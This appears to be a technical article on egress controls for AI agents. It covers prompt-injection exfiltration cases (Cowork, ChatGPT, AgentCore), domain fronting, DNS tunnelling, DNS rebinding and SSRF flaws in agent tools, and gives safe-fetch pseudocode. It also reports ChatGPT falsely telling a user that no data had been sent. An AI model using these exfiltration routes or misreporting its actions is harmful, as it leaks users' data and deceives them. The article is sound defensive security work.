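PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injected instructions, also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account in a separate test with a malicious integration guide. Both were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

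Anthropic already knew about the weakness. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in October 2025 in the code interpreter of Claude's chat product and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but its list of approved domains began with `api.anthropic.com`. The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused many variations before Rehberger found another that worked. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB.

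Rehberger reported this on 25 October. The report was closed within an hour as an out-of-scope model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed the closure on a problem in its process. Rehberger had suggested fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was still there when Cowork came out.

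Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic's first response, in January, stressed that users should monitor what the agent does. The company also said it planned to update the virtual machine and how it interacts with the API. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the finished fix, which is close to Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside the virtual machine decrypts requests to Anthropic's API, forwards only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, and rejects any that use another key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the attacker's behalf.

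The check has to happen on the user's side, because the attacker's key is valid and Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's request. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", which gives access to every function available at that domain.

The fix has limits. It works neatly because Anthropic issues the tokens, runs the API and builds the sandbox, but most operators control only one or two of those. The check also runs in the same virtual machine as the code it restricts, so it is probably easier to tamper with than a proxy outside. The fix also adds more custom software, and Anthropic notes that the standard isolation tools in its products held up well while its own allowlist proxy failed.

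### Telling one customer from another

To keep data from going to the wrong customer of a shared service, the filter has to read the part of the request that identifies the customer, and that part differs from service to service.

| Destination | What identifies the recipient | Check that can tell recipients apart |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud server with its own host name | The host name | An exact entry on the allowlist |
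| A GitHub repository or a Google Form | The path | A rule on paths, after decryption |
| Anthropic's API | The credential | A check on the credential, after decryption |

Allowing only exact names takes the least work of these, since the filter doesn't have to decrypt anything. PromptArmor advises companies to approve the full name of the one Azure server they need and to avoid wildcards such as `*.azure.com`. This only helps if the provider gives each customer a separate name. An exact entry for `github.com` still covers every repository on the site.

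Formal, which sells network proxies, argues in *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* that operators therefore need rules on the content of requests. A proxy that decrypts traffic could separate downloads from uploads, as OpenShell's rules do, and could also let the agent upload code only to the operator's own repositories. Someone has to learn each service's API well enough to write such rules, and revise them when the API changes. An agent can still leak data without breaking any rule if it is allowed to write somewhere strangers can read, such as one of the operator's public repositories.

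Refusing credentials that the operator didn't issue would have stopped the Cowork attack and would also stop the attack on the hosted tracker. It doesn't stop data leaving through Google Forms, because people can submit a form without a credential. The proxy also has to check every place where a service accepts a key. If it checks only the usual header but the service also accepts keys in the URL, the attacker can put theirs there.

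### When a different site answers

Domain fronting lets a client show an approved name to the filter while sending its request to another site. An HTTPS request through a proxy normally names the destination in three places: the CONNECT request, the SNI, and the Host header of the HTTP request inside. Encryption hides only the Host header from the proxy, so the client puts the approved name in the first two places and the other site's name in the Host header.

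Domain fronting depends on content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve many customers' sites from the same machines. After decrypting a request, a CDN's machine uses the Host header to choose which customer's site answers. According to MITRE's *Proxy* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, fronting can work when both sites use the same CDN and the CDN doesn't require the SNI and Host header to match. In one variation, the client leaves the SNI blank, which may get past a CDN that compares the names only when both are present. A firewall that requires an approved SNI would block this variation, but a proxy that reads only the CONNECT request would not.

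Fronting is harder to detect than the false SNI that AWS warns about. A filter could detect a false SNI by looking up the approved name and checking whether the client is connecting to an address that belongs to it. With fronting, the address does belong to the approved name and the certificate is genuine, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic has no mismatch to detect.

Some providers have blocked this route. Microsoft's *General availability* (2023) says that two of its content delivery services had blocked fronting for newly created resources since November 2022. In September 2023, after customer feedback, Microsoft relaxed the rule to allow mismatched names if both belong to the same Azure subscription, which still prevents one customer from disguising traffic as another's.

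*CensorLess* (2026), which presents a system for getting around internet censorship, reports that domain fronting works on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. The client connects to a permitted Lambda address and names a different destination in the encrypted Host header. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes censorship-circumvention software, Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Functions, rejects such requests. Companies that run agents face the same technical problem as censors. Even if a company allows only the exact name of its own Lambda function, an attacker's function on the same platform could still receive the data.

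The remedy is to decrypt the request and also check the Host header against the allowlist. Rejecting every mismatch would be simpler, but Microsoft's change of mind suggests that some legitimate customers rely on mismatched names. The check covers only traffic the proxy decrypts. Docker says its proxy can't detect fronting on hosts the operator has exempted from decryption, for example because a program uses certificate pinning. Claude Code doesn't decrypt by default, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that fronting may get past the filter in some cases.

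MITRE lists the espionage group APT29 among those who have used fronting, so the threat isn't theoretical. But it takes more effort than opening a free account, and the attacks on Cowork, Superhuman and Codex needed nothing so elaborate. Operators who have to choose should probably deal with the shared services on their lists first. (Formal uses "domain fronting" more loosely, for the range of things one can do on a single domain. That is the shared-service problem, and comparing names won't solve it.)

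### Lookups that carry data

When a program looks up a host name, its DNS resolver passes the query on until it reaches the name server responsible for that domain. If an attacker owns the domain, the attacker's server receives the full name that the program looked up. Malicious code can therefore send out data in small pieces by putting them in the names it looks up, without connecting to anything. The answers can carry small amounts of data back, so the attacker can also send instructions. DNS rebinding is a different attack, in which the attacker changes the address that a name leads to.

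BeyondTrust, a security company, found this weakness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its Code Interpreter runs code that agents write, and had a network setting called Sandbox that AWS advertised as offering complete isolation. The researchers told the interpreter to contact a server of theirs. The command appeared to fail, but the lookup had reached them. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives the following timeline:

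- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reports the problem. AWS reproduces it three days later, and asks for a demonstration of two-way communication.
- **20 October:** BeyondTrust submits one in which a person can run commands in the sandbox and read the results, entirely through lookups.
- **1 November:** AWS deploys a fix.
- **17 November:** AWS says that it has rolled the fix back because of "other factors" and is working on a better one.
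- **23 December:** AWS says that it will not fix the problem and will change its description of Sandbox mode instead.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust publishes its findings.
- **15 April 2026:** AWS closes the channel.

AWS had rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, but said publicly that its services were operating as expected. It said Sandbox mode resolved domain names so that code could use S3, Amazon's storage service. This explains why the sandbox had to resolve Amazon's domain names, but not why it also resolved all others.

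How much an attacker could take depended on the interpreter's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. In the demonstration, the researchers copied sample customer records and API keys out of S3 using only DNS lookups.

While Sandbox mode remained open, AWS pointed customers who wanted full control to VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's private network. Gebala tested all the modes on 26 April, eleven days after the fix, and reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode needed one more step.

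| Mode | Lookups of outside names | Connections to outside sites |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Work | Work |
| Sandbox, after the fix | Fail | Fail |
| VPC, without a DNS filter | Work | Fail |
| VPC, with a DNS filter | Fail | Fail |

The private network in the third row had no route to the internet, but outside names still resolved because AWS's resolver, which every such network uses by default, will look up any name on a program's behalf. A DNS filter that permits only Amazon's names stopped these lookups. Gebala tested one account in one region and didn't set up a name server to receive data, but BeyondTrust had already shown that the rest of the attack works.

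Gebala found Sandbox mode more restrictive than Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported on 7 April, and wondered whether the group had really tested Public mode. According to BeyondTrust's timeline, AWS made its change between the report and Gebala's tests, which is a simpler explanation for the difference.

The repaired Sandbox mode can still connect to S3, which stores data for all of Amazon's customers. Gebala notes that a hijacked agent could in theory copy data to an attacker's bucket if its role allowed that, and recommends narrower permissions. Those would limit what the agent's own credentials can do, but may not stop a request that carries the attacker's AWS key. The Cowork attack also used a key belonging to the attacker.

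ChatGPT had a similar weakness. It runs code for data analysis in a container that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container blocked ordinary connections but still resolved external domain names. If a user pasted in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a productivity tip, ChatGPT could then leak a summary of each new message to the attacker.

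An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom version of ChatGPT. The researchers made one that acted as a personal doctor and gave it a PDF of laboratory results. Their server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom version sends data to an outside service, but the system did not treat a lookup as sending data. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

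The most thorough remedy is to resolve names only at the proxy, and only after they pass the allowlist, as Claude Code's shell sandbox does. Code in the sandbox then has no resolver of its own. If the proxy instead resolves every name before checking the allowlist, perhaps to inspect its address, it will leak the data in the lookup before it refuses the connection.

This remedy breaks programs that have to do their own lookups. It also doesn't cover software outside the sandbox, such as Claude Code's local MCP servers. A DNS filter like the one Gebala used is easier to add to an existing network, but it covers only the lookups that go through the filtered resolver, so the firewall also has to block DNS traffic to any other resolver.

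The connection tests described for the operations agent would not have found either flaw, because every connection failed as it should. From inside the sandbox, the company also needs to look up an unlisted name under a domain whose name server it controls, then check that server's log for the query. The log is necessary because, as BeyondTrust found, an error message in the sandbox does not prove that the query was blocked.

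### Main defence or false assurance?

PromptArmor, which has published several of these attacks, still calls the domain allowlist the "primary defense" against exfiltration over HTTP. A February 2026 exercise at Anthropic supports this view. One of the company's researchers tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model and classifiers had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

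Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A default-deny list still applies when an attack succeeds.

The argument that these filters give false assurance rests largely on how vendors labelled their settings. Users had reason to believe that "Package managers only" permitted only package downloads, and that a sandbox with "complete isolation" let no data out. Rehberger explicitly warned about the first label. Someone who believes such a label may give the agent files and permissions they would otherwise withhold, so a leaky filter could be worse than no filter and a warning that there is none.

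Practitioners who write about the limits of allowlists mostly want to keep them. Gupta, in *Egress Control for AI Agents*, calls default-deny egress the most effective single control for agent security, but adds that an allowlist alone will not stop exfiltration. Even *Why domain allowlists aren't enough for AI agent security*, a post from the maker of a traffic-inspection tool, says that teams with only an allowlist are better off than those whose agents have open access.

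The published cases don't show how much an allowlist helps. They are demonstrations by researchers, some of whose employers sell defences, and they prove that a route exists but not how often criminals use it. They are also a skewed sample, because researchers write up the attacks that get past a filter, while blocked attacks usually leave only a line in a log.

The cases suggest that an allowlist is about as strong as its most open entry. If the list includes GitHub, npm or Google Docs without further rules, an attacker who controls only the agent's instructions needs just a free account to get data out. Such a list would still stop an attacker who hadn't adapted to it, but it seems too weak to be a main defence. If the company owns every host on the list, the attacker has to find another weakness, such as DNS.

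The cloud provider's API is the most worrying entry on the operations agent's allowlist. The company can't remove it, because the agent needs it to restart servers. But all of the provider's customers use the same host, and an attacker can become a customer too. That entry needs a proxy that rejects any credential the company didn't issue. For a tracker that the company runs itself, allowing only the exact hostname is probably enough.

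## How can an approved host name lead to a forbidden address?

Even an exact entry on an allowlist approves only a name, and whoever controls the domain's DNS records chooses the address behind it. If that address is 127.0.0.1 or 169.254.169.254, a request that passed the name check goes to the agent's own machine or to the cloud metadata service.

The operations agent is most exposed when it opens links. Its tracker, monitoring service and cloud API have fixed names, but an alert may link to a graph on any website. Suppose the company gives the agent a separate tool for opening these links, and the tool may fetch any public page but nothing on the internal network. A list of names can't enforce that rule, because an attacker can register a new name and point it at any address, including an internal one, so the tool has to check addresses.

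### Two lookups with different answers

An attacker who owns `attacker.example` could simply publish a DNS record that points `graphs.attacker.example` at 169.254.169.254. A tool that looks up the name and checks the address will refuse it. To get past that check, the attacker can use DNS rebinding, which means changing the address that a name resolves to after the check. (In the better-known form of the attack, a web page does this from inside someone's browser. Here, the agent's own tool sends the request.)

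Rebinding works when one piece of code checks the URL and another fetches it. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | The agent's tool | The attacker's name server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The validator looks up `graphs.attacker.example` | Returns 198.51.100.7, a public address |
| 20 ms | The validator accepts the address and approves the URL | |
| 21 ms | The HTTP client receives the URL, which still contains the name, and looks up the name again | Returns 169.254.169.254 |
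| 40 ms | The client connects to the metadata service and requests the path in the URL | |
| 45 ms | The tool passes the reply to the model | |

Every DNS answer includes a time-to-live, the number of seconds for which other software may reuse it. The attacker sets this to zero so the second lookup goes back to the attacker's server. Some resolvers keep answers longer than they should, in which case the attack works only if the stored answer expires between the check and the fetch.

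Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the program checks one address and then uses another. Neither a stricter check nor a third lookup just before the fetch helps, because the HTTP client still makes its own lookup afterwards. Syed's draft therefore calls for servers to validate the address when they connect, not when they parse the URL.

### A safe way to fetch a URL

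The remedy is address pinning. The program looks up the name once, checks the answer, and connects to exactly that address. A complete fetch needs several other steps around it:

1. Parse the URL once into its scheme, host, port and path, and use only those parts from then on.
2. Refuse every scheme except `https`, or except `http` and `https` if the tool has to read older sites. This rules out `file:` URLs, which read files on the local disk.
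3. If the tool has an allowlist, compare the host with it. This comes before the lookup because a lookup can itself carry data out.
4. Look up the host and collect every address in the answer. If the lookup fails or times out, stop.
5. Stop if any of those addresses is private, loopback, link-local or otherwise not public.
6. Connect to one of the checked addresses by number, so that no second lookup takes place.
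7. Keep the original name for everything inside the connection: the SNI, the certificate check and the Host header.
8. If the reply is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new URL, and choose the credential again for the new host. Give up after a few redirects.

In the pseudocode below, `require` ends the fetch with an error if its condition is false. For simplicity, this version sends no credential.

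```
function safe_fetch(url, redirects_left = 3):
    u = parse(url)
    require u.scheme == "https"
    require allowlist_permits(u.host, u.port)    # omit if any public site is allowed

    addresses = look_up_all(u.host)              # an error or timeout ends the fetch
    require addresses is not empty
    for each a in addresses:
        require is_public(a)

    connection = connect(addresses[0], u.port)   # a number, so no second lookup
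    start_tls(connection, name = u.host)         # the certificate must match the name
    reply = send(connection, "GET", u.path, host_header = u.host)

    if reply is a redirect:
        require redirects_left > 0
        next_url = absolute_url(u, reply.location)
        return safe_fetch(next_url, redirects_left - 1)
    return reply
```

A home-made version is most likely to go wrong at step 7. The pin should change only the address that the program connects to, leaving the host name in the URL. If a programmer replaces that name with the IP address, the TLS connection fails, because the site's certificate is for the name and a server that hosts many sites can't identify the requested site. The programmer may then turn off certificate checks, which lets anyone on the network path impersonate the site.

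It should also last for only one request. Services often move to new addresses, and a cloud provider may give an old address to another customer. OpenAI raises a related problem with its example development container for Codex, which uses a firewall to restrict outgoing traffic. OpenAI says companies that rely on domain names for isolation need a firewall that follows DNS changes or refreshes its addresses as they expire.

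Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so the tool would check only the first URL. The programmer has to turn that feature off and handle each redirect in the tool's own code. Syed recommends not following redirects by default. That is sensible for a ticket API, which rarely needs redirects, but it would break a tool for opening links.

### Which addresses to refuse

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists the main ranges to block. The number after the slash shows how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address whose first number is 10.

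| Range | What uses it |
|---|---|
| 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and 10.0.0.0/8 | Private networks |
| 127.0.0.0/8 and `::1` | Loopback |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local addresses, including the cloud metadata service |
| `fc00::/7` and `fe80::/10` | Private and link-local IPv6 networks |

This list is a good start, but it leaves out 0.0.0.0, which reaches the local machine on Linux, and 100.64.0.0/10, the range in which Alibaba Cloud puts its metadata service. Permitting only public addresses is safer than blocking known internal ranges, for the same reason that an allowlist of names is safer than a blocklist.

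The address 127.0.0.1 can also be written in many ways. Much networking software treats the decimal number 2130706433, the hexadecimal 0x7f000001 and the short form 127.1 as the same address. A filter that compares text will miss some of these forms. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2902* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this fault in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents. The MCP guidance warns developers against writing their own IP validation, because attackers know encodings that custom code often misses. Checking the numeric address that the resolver returns avoids most of the problem, because the resolver has already converted every form to the same number.

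A forbidden IPv4 address can also be hidden inside an IPv6 address. For example, `::ffff:169.254.169.254` can lead to the metadata service, but it matches none of the IPv4 ranges in the table. The program has to extract the inner address before checking it, or use a library that recognises the form. According to Corgea's *praisonaiagents*, an advisory on another PraisonAI flaw, Python's standard address library flags this form and several rarer ones. The library's tests for private and reserved addresses both miss `fec0::/10`, an obsolete range for private IPv6 networks, though the advisory considers that gap minor on modern systems.

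A single name can also have several addresses, and a client that can't reach the first will often try the next. If the validator checks only the first, an attacker can list a public address that refuses connections, followed by an internal one. The attacker doesn't need to change the DNS records during the attack, and timing matters little. The validator can prevent this by refusing the whole DNS answer if any address in it is forbidden, but this also blocks a few harmless sites whose records include such an address by mistake.

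Some attacks exploit URL parsing, before any DNS lookup. In the URL `http://127.0.0.1:6666\@1.1.1.1`, the backslash makes it unclear where the host name ends. PraisonAI's validator read the host as 1.1.1.1, a public address, and approved it. The HTTP library then connected to port 6666 on 127.0.0.1, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2950* (2026) records. If the program parses the URL once and passes on the parts, the check and the connection use the same host.

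Pinning the address in the tool has no effect if another program makes the connection. When a tool uses a forward proxy, it normally sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks up the address. The tool could send the checked address instead, but a proxy that checks CONNECT requests against a list of domains would then have no domain to check. Checking the address in the program that opens the final connection is simpler. The MCP guidance suggests an egress proxy such as Smokescreen, which is designed to block internal destinations.

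### How guards in agent software have failed

Agent software has at one time or another omitted nearly every step of the safe fetch. Some products made no check, while others made a good one and then connected by a route that bypassed it.

| Fault | Product | Flaw | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination set by a request header | mcp-atlassian | CVE-2026-27826 | 8.2 | 0.17.0 |
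| Check without a DNS lookup | PraisonAI | CVE-2026-55526 | 8.5 | 1.6.58 |
| Check, then a second lookup | PraisonAI's `web_crawl` | DNS rebinding | 8.4 | 1.6.78 |
| Check, then a second lookup | LangChain | GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r | 3.1 | 1.1.14 |
| Check, then a second lookup | OpenClaw's browser | CVE-2026-43582 | 4.9 | 2026.4.10 |
| Pinning lost to a proxy setting | OpenClaw's web tools | GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375 | 6.1 | 2026.3.2 |

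The scores come from different versions of the rating system, so small differences mean little.

Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes how the MCP server for MarkItDown, Microsoft's document-to-Markdown converter, accepted any address, including that of the metadata service. On an Amazon virtual machine, an attacker could use the server to obtain the machine's credentials. The server also accepted `file:` URLs, so it could read local files. The recommended fix is to let the server accept connections only from its own machine, because it has no authentication. This blocks other machines on the network, but an agent on the same machine can still call the tool with a URL from a planted alert.

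In mcp-atlassian, a popular MCP server for Atlassian's ticket and document systems, the flaw was in shared code that handled incoming requests, not in the tools. This code read two custom headers to decide which Atlassian site to contact, and it didn't validate either one. By default, the server also accepted unauthenticated connections from the whole local network, so anyone on that network could send a header that redirected the server's outgoing requests to their own machine. Researchers combined this with a second flaw, which let a downloaded attachment overwrite files outside its intended folder, and were able to run code on a developer's computer.

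A check for private addresses would not have prevented this redirection, because the attacker's machine could have an ordinary public address. The fix instead added a domain allowlist to restrict the server to the sites it was supposed to contact. Validation inside each tool would also have missed the fault, because the shared code had already set the destination. This is a good reason to put the checks in the code that opens connections.

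PraisonAI's web tools had a guard that recognised internal addresses in many spellings but never looked up the address for a host name. According to a comment in the code, the guard detected when a name "resolves to" an internal target. The researcher Kai Aizen showed that it made no lookup by replacing Python's lookup function with one that would raise an error if called. The guard approved the name without triggering the error. An attacker therefore needed only a fixed DNS record that pointed to an internal address, without any rebinding. Public services provide such names, including `127.0.0.1.nip.io`, which resolves to 127.0.0.1. Once the guard approved such a name, the tool returned the internal page to the model.

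Another file in the same package already contained the correct check. OSV's *CVE-2026-55526* (2026) says that version 1.6.58 added DNS lookups to the guard and made it refuse names that fail to resolve. But VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 DNS Rebinding SSRF via web_crawl* reports that, until version 1.6.78, the page-crawling tool checked the address from one lookup and then connected using a second lookup, so rebinding still worked.

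PraisonAI could also call a web address when a job finished, a feature known as a webhook. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55537* found two faults in it. The validator accepted any name whose lookup failed, and the program looked up the name again when it made the call, minutes or hours later. That delay gave an attacker time to change the DNS record by hand. A related report in GitLab's database attributes the gap to an apparently incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. PraisonAI's developers seem to have fixed the particular attack in each report but left the next variation open. A single shared fetch function would have made this less likely.

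LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, had a similar gap in its token-counting code. To estimate how many tokens an image would use, the library fetched the image and measured it. An earlier fix had added URL checks, a 50 MB size limit and a five-second timeout, according to Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF via image_url token counting in ChatOpenAI.get_num_tokens_from_messages*. But the library still used one DNS lookup to check the URL and another to fetch the image.

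LangChain's flaw has a much lower severity score than PraisonAI's, although both projects made the same mistake. PraisonAI returned the text of internal pages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) explains that LangChain passed the reply straight to an image library to read the image's dimensions and never showed the contents to the caller. At most, an attacker could infer from errors or delays whether an internal port was open. LangChain's fix, described in GCVE's *GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r* (2026), closely follows the safe fetch. It looks up the name once, checks every address, pins the connection and refuses redirects.

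OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can control a Chromium browser. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reports that the agent's code checked one address while Chromium could connect to another. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.10* rates this flaw as medium severity. Pinning is harder with a browser, which looks up names itself and may look up dozens for one page. OpenClaw's developers instead made the restrictive browser policy refuse any host name that isn't on the allowlist. This stops an attacker from supplying a name, but the agent can no longer browse freely under that policy.

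OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's page-fetching tools pinned addresses, but could bypass the pin if an operator had set a proxy environment variable. OpenClaw still checked the address, but could then send the request through the proxy instead of the pinned connection. An attacker could therefore reach internal systems that were accessible from the proxy. The fix keeps the pin for untrusted URLs and allows the proxy only for trusted destinations, through a setting marked as dangerous.

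That repair may conflict with an egress proxy. Operators often set those same variables to send all traffic through a domain filter. If OpenClaw now connects directly for untrusted URLs, the fetch bypasses the filter, or fails if the network blocks direct connections. An operator with a trustworthy egress proxy would do better to check addresses at the proxy and have OpenClaw use it for all requests.

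Bishop Fox reports another flaw, CVE-2026-41297, in the code that downloaded plugins from the OpenClaw marketplace. The code followed redirects without checking them, so a request to an approved address could end up at an internal server.

### When rebinding matters

In a rebinding attack, the attacker must control the DNS records of a name that the policy allows. For an exact entry such as `tickets.example.com`, they would have to take over the company's DNS account or buy the domain after its registration lapsed. With that much control, they could do something worse than rebinding: point the name at their own server, obtain a valid certificate for it, and collect every token the agent sends. An address check is therefore a useful second defence for the operations agent's three fixed services, but it adds fairly little.

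An attacker can more easily point an approved name at a forbidden address when the allowlist uses wildcards and strangers can create names under the approved domain. The attack is easiest when a tool may open any link, because the attacker then needs only a domain of their own.

Certificate checks stop many of the remaining attacks. If the URL starts with `https`, the client checks for a valid certificate for `graphs.attacker.example` before sending the request. The metadata service uses plain HTTP and can't provide one, and an internal web server's certificate has the wrong name. The connection fails before the internal service receives the request, although the attacker may still learn from the error that something was listening. These checks don't protect the tool if it accepts `http` URLs, ignores certificate errors, or follows a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP.

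The risk also depends on what is at the forbidden address. The large cloud providers' newer metadata services require a special header or a token from a separate request, which a simple page-fetching tool can't supply. But many machines still accept the older protocol, and internal administrative pages often have no such protection.

Where the tool runs may matter more than how it checks addresses. Bishop Fox recommends running an MCP server in a container or network namespace with no route to internal services, so that a forged request can't reach them even if the address check fails. The company could run the link-opening tool this way, on a machine with no permission to restart servers. It should also block 169.254.169.254 explicitly, because a container on a cloud machine can often reach the host's metadata service. Tools that need both the public web and the internal network still need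 address checks, although the company can often split such a tool in two.

### What coding agents check

Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's sandbox proxy connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to. It now looks up each approved name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. Anthropic counts loopback addresses, link-local addresses (including the metadata service's), and any address assigned to the user's own machine as local. The last kind matters because a program listening on all network interfaces can be reached at the machine's ordinary network address as well as at 127.0.0.1.

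The check has several exceptions:

- `localhost` and names ending in `.localhost` may resolve to loopback.
- An approved name may resolve to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, so that intranet sites work.
- The check doesn't apply when a command requests an IP address directly. The allowlist and the permission mode decide those connections.
- The proxy skips the check when it sends traffic through a company's upstream proxy, because that proxy looks up the name.
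- Traffic to a custom proxy that replaces the built-in one gets no check from Claude Code.

The exception for private ranges matters most to a company. If an attacker controls the DNS records of an approved name, they can point it at a database on 10.0.0.5, and Claude Code will connect. That risk is reasonable to accept for access to intranet sites when the allowlist is short and exact, but harder to justify when it includes broad wildcards. The exception for direct IP addresses matters less with the strict allowlist on, because the proxy then refuses any address that isn't listed.

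Anthropic's rule covers only names whose addresses are all local, so it doesn't cover a name that resolves to one public and one local address. That is safe if the proxy avoids the local address, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the proxy connects to the address it checked or looks up the name again. Pinning the checked address should be easy, because the same program does the lookup and opens the connection, but an operator who expects hostile DNS shouldn't assume that the proxy does it.

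Developers sometimes use a name such as `myapp.test` for a server on their own machine, and the new check blocks connections to it. They can fix this by also adding the server's IP address and port to the allowlist. An entry for `127.0.0.1` without a port would allow access to every service listening on that address.

| An approved name resolves to | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex | Docker's experimental sandbox |
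|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 or 169.254.169.254 | Refuses | Refuses | Skips the address check |
| 10.0.0.5, on a private network | Connects | Refuses | Skips the address check |

The table shows default behaviour for names that an operator has explicitly allowed. Codex is stricter than Claude Code about private networks. Users can make an exception for one local address by listing it exactly, but not by using a wildcard. Codex also refuses a name if the lookup fails or times out. But OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and says that full prevention would require pinning addresses through to the connection. It recommends that anyone who expects hostile DNS also enforce limits at a lower layer.

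Docker's experimental sandbox did not apply its block on private and local addresses to hosts that the operator had explicitly allowed. Docker gave performance as the reason. Skipping the check seems a poor choice, because comparing an address with eight ranges takes almost no time compared with opening a network connection. Without the check, an operator who approves a name also approves any address the name's owner chooses.

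### Addresses supplied by an MCP server

MCP clients fetch some URLs before the agent has called any tool. When a client connects to a server that requires a login, it has to find out where to obtain a token. It does this through OAuth, the common standard for issuing such tokens, by following addresses that the server supplies:

1. The server refuses the first request and returns a header with the URL of a document about itself.
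2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more authorization servers, the systems that issue tokens.
3. The client fetches a description of an authorization server, which contains further URLs for logging in and requesting a token.

A malicious MCP server can put an internal address at any of these points, or a host name that it later rebinds to one. The model isn't involved in these requests, so it can't prevent them even if it refuses every suspicious instruction. The client obtains the token with a POST request, which an internal service at that address might treat as a command. The attacker may also learn from the client's error messages which internal addresses responded.

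The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires clients running on a server to consider these risks. It recommends that they require HTTPS in production, block private and reserved address ranges, apply the same rules to redirects, and perhaps turn off automatic redirects. It suggests that operators use an egress proxy and tells developers to consider pinning DNS results between the check and the request.

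Most of this is advice. Clients must only consider the problem and choose suitable protections, so one could comply without pinning anything. The requirement also applies only to clients deployed on servers, understandably, since a server usually sits closer to cloud credentials and internal systems. But a developer's laptop may run databases and administrative tools on loopback, and a malicious MCP server could supply those addresses too.

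A company that connects its agent to a few known servers can put their authorization servers on the allowlist and refuse all other discovery URLs. A general-purpose client can't do this because its users may add unknown servers. It has to rely mainly on the address check, which should include pinning.

A client could exploit the same weakness in some authorization servers. These servers let a client identify itself with the URL of a document that describes it, then fetch that URL. An unknown client could supply the address of an administrative page that only the authorization server can reach. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses and using egress proxies here too.

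### Testing the address check

Asking a tool to fetch 169.254.169.254 doesn't show whether it resists rebinding. PraisonAI's guard would have passed that test. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, tries an outside host, a redirect to a restricted address and a direct request to the metadata service, but none of these probes changes a DNS answer between two lookups. Syed has tested the scanner only against purpose-built examples, not production systems.

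For the operations agent's link-opening tool, the company could start a harmless web server on 127.0.0.1, watch its log, and have the tool fetch URLs that lead there in different ways:

- A name with a fixed record for 127.0.0.1
- A name with one public address and one loopback address
- A name whose server alternates between a public address and 127.0.0.1
- A public page that redirects to `http://127.0.0.1/`
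- The same address written as 2130706433 and as `::ffff:127.0.0.1`

No request should appear in the log. The company should try the alternating name many times, because caching may hide a second lookup. If the tool accepts plain HTTP, the company should use it for these tests, since a certificate error could hide a missing address check. It should then repeat the tests with the proxy variables set. If the proxy does the lookup, loopback means the proxy's machine, so the company should watch a test server there too.

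## How can a web page take control of an agent's local tool server?

Besides steering an agent's own requests to a forbidden address, an attacker can use DNS rebinding to make a web page in someone's browser send requests to a tool server that only the agent should call. Address pinning doesn't prevent this because it protects only outbound requests, and the agent's allowlist doesn't because this traffic never passes through the agent's proxy.

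Suppose an engineer at the company is testing the operations agent on a laptop. An MCP server on the laptop holds a cloud credential and offers a tool called `restart_server`. It accepts HTTP requests at `http://127.0.0.1:3000/mcp` without a login. The engineer considers this safe because only programs on the laptop can reach a loopback address, but the browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the engineer visits.

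### Why browsers compare names

Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy. Jackson, Barth and colleagues (2009), in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, define an origin as the scheme, host name and port of a URL, so two URLs have the same origin only if all three match. A script can read replies from its own origin. It can send some requests to other origins, but normally can't read the replies. A script from `https://attacker.example` therefore can't normally read replies from a local server at `http://127.0.0.1:3000`.

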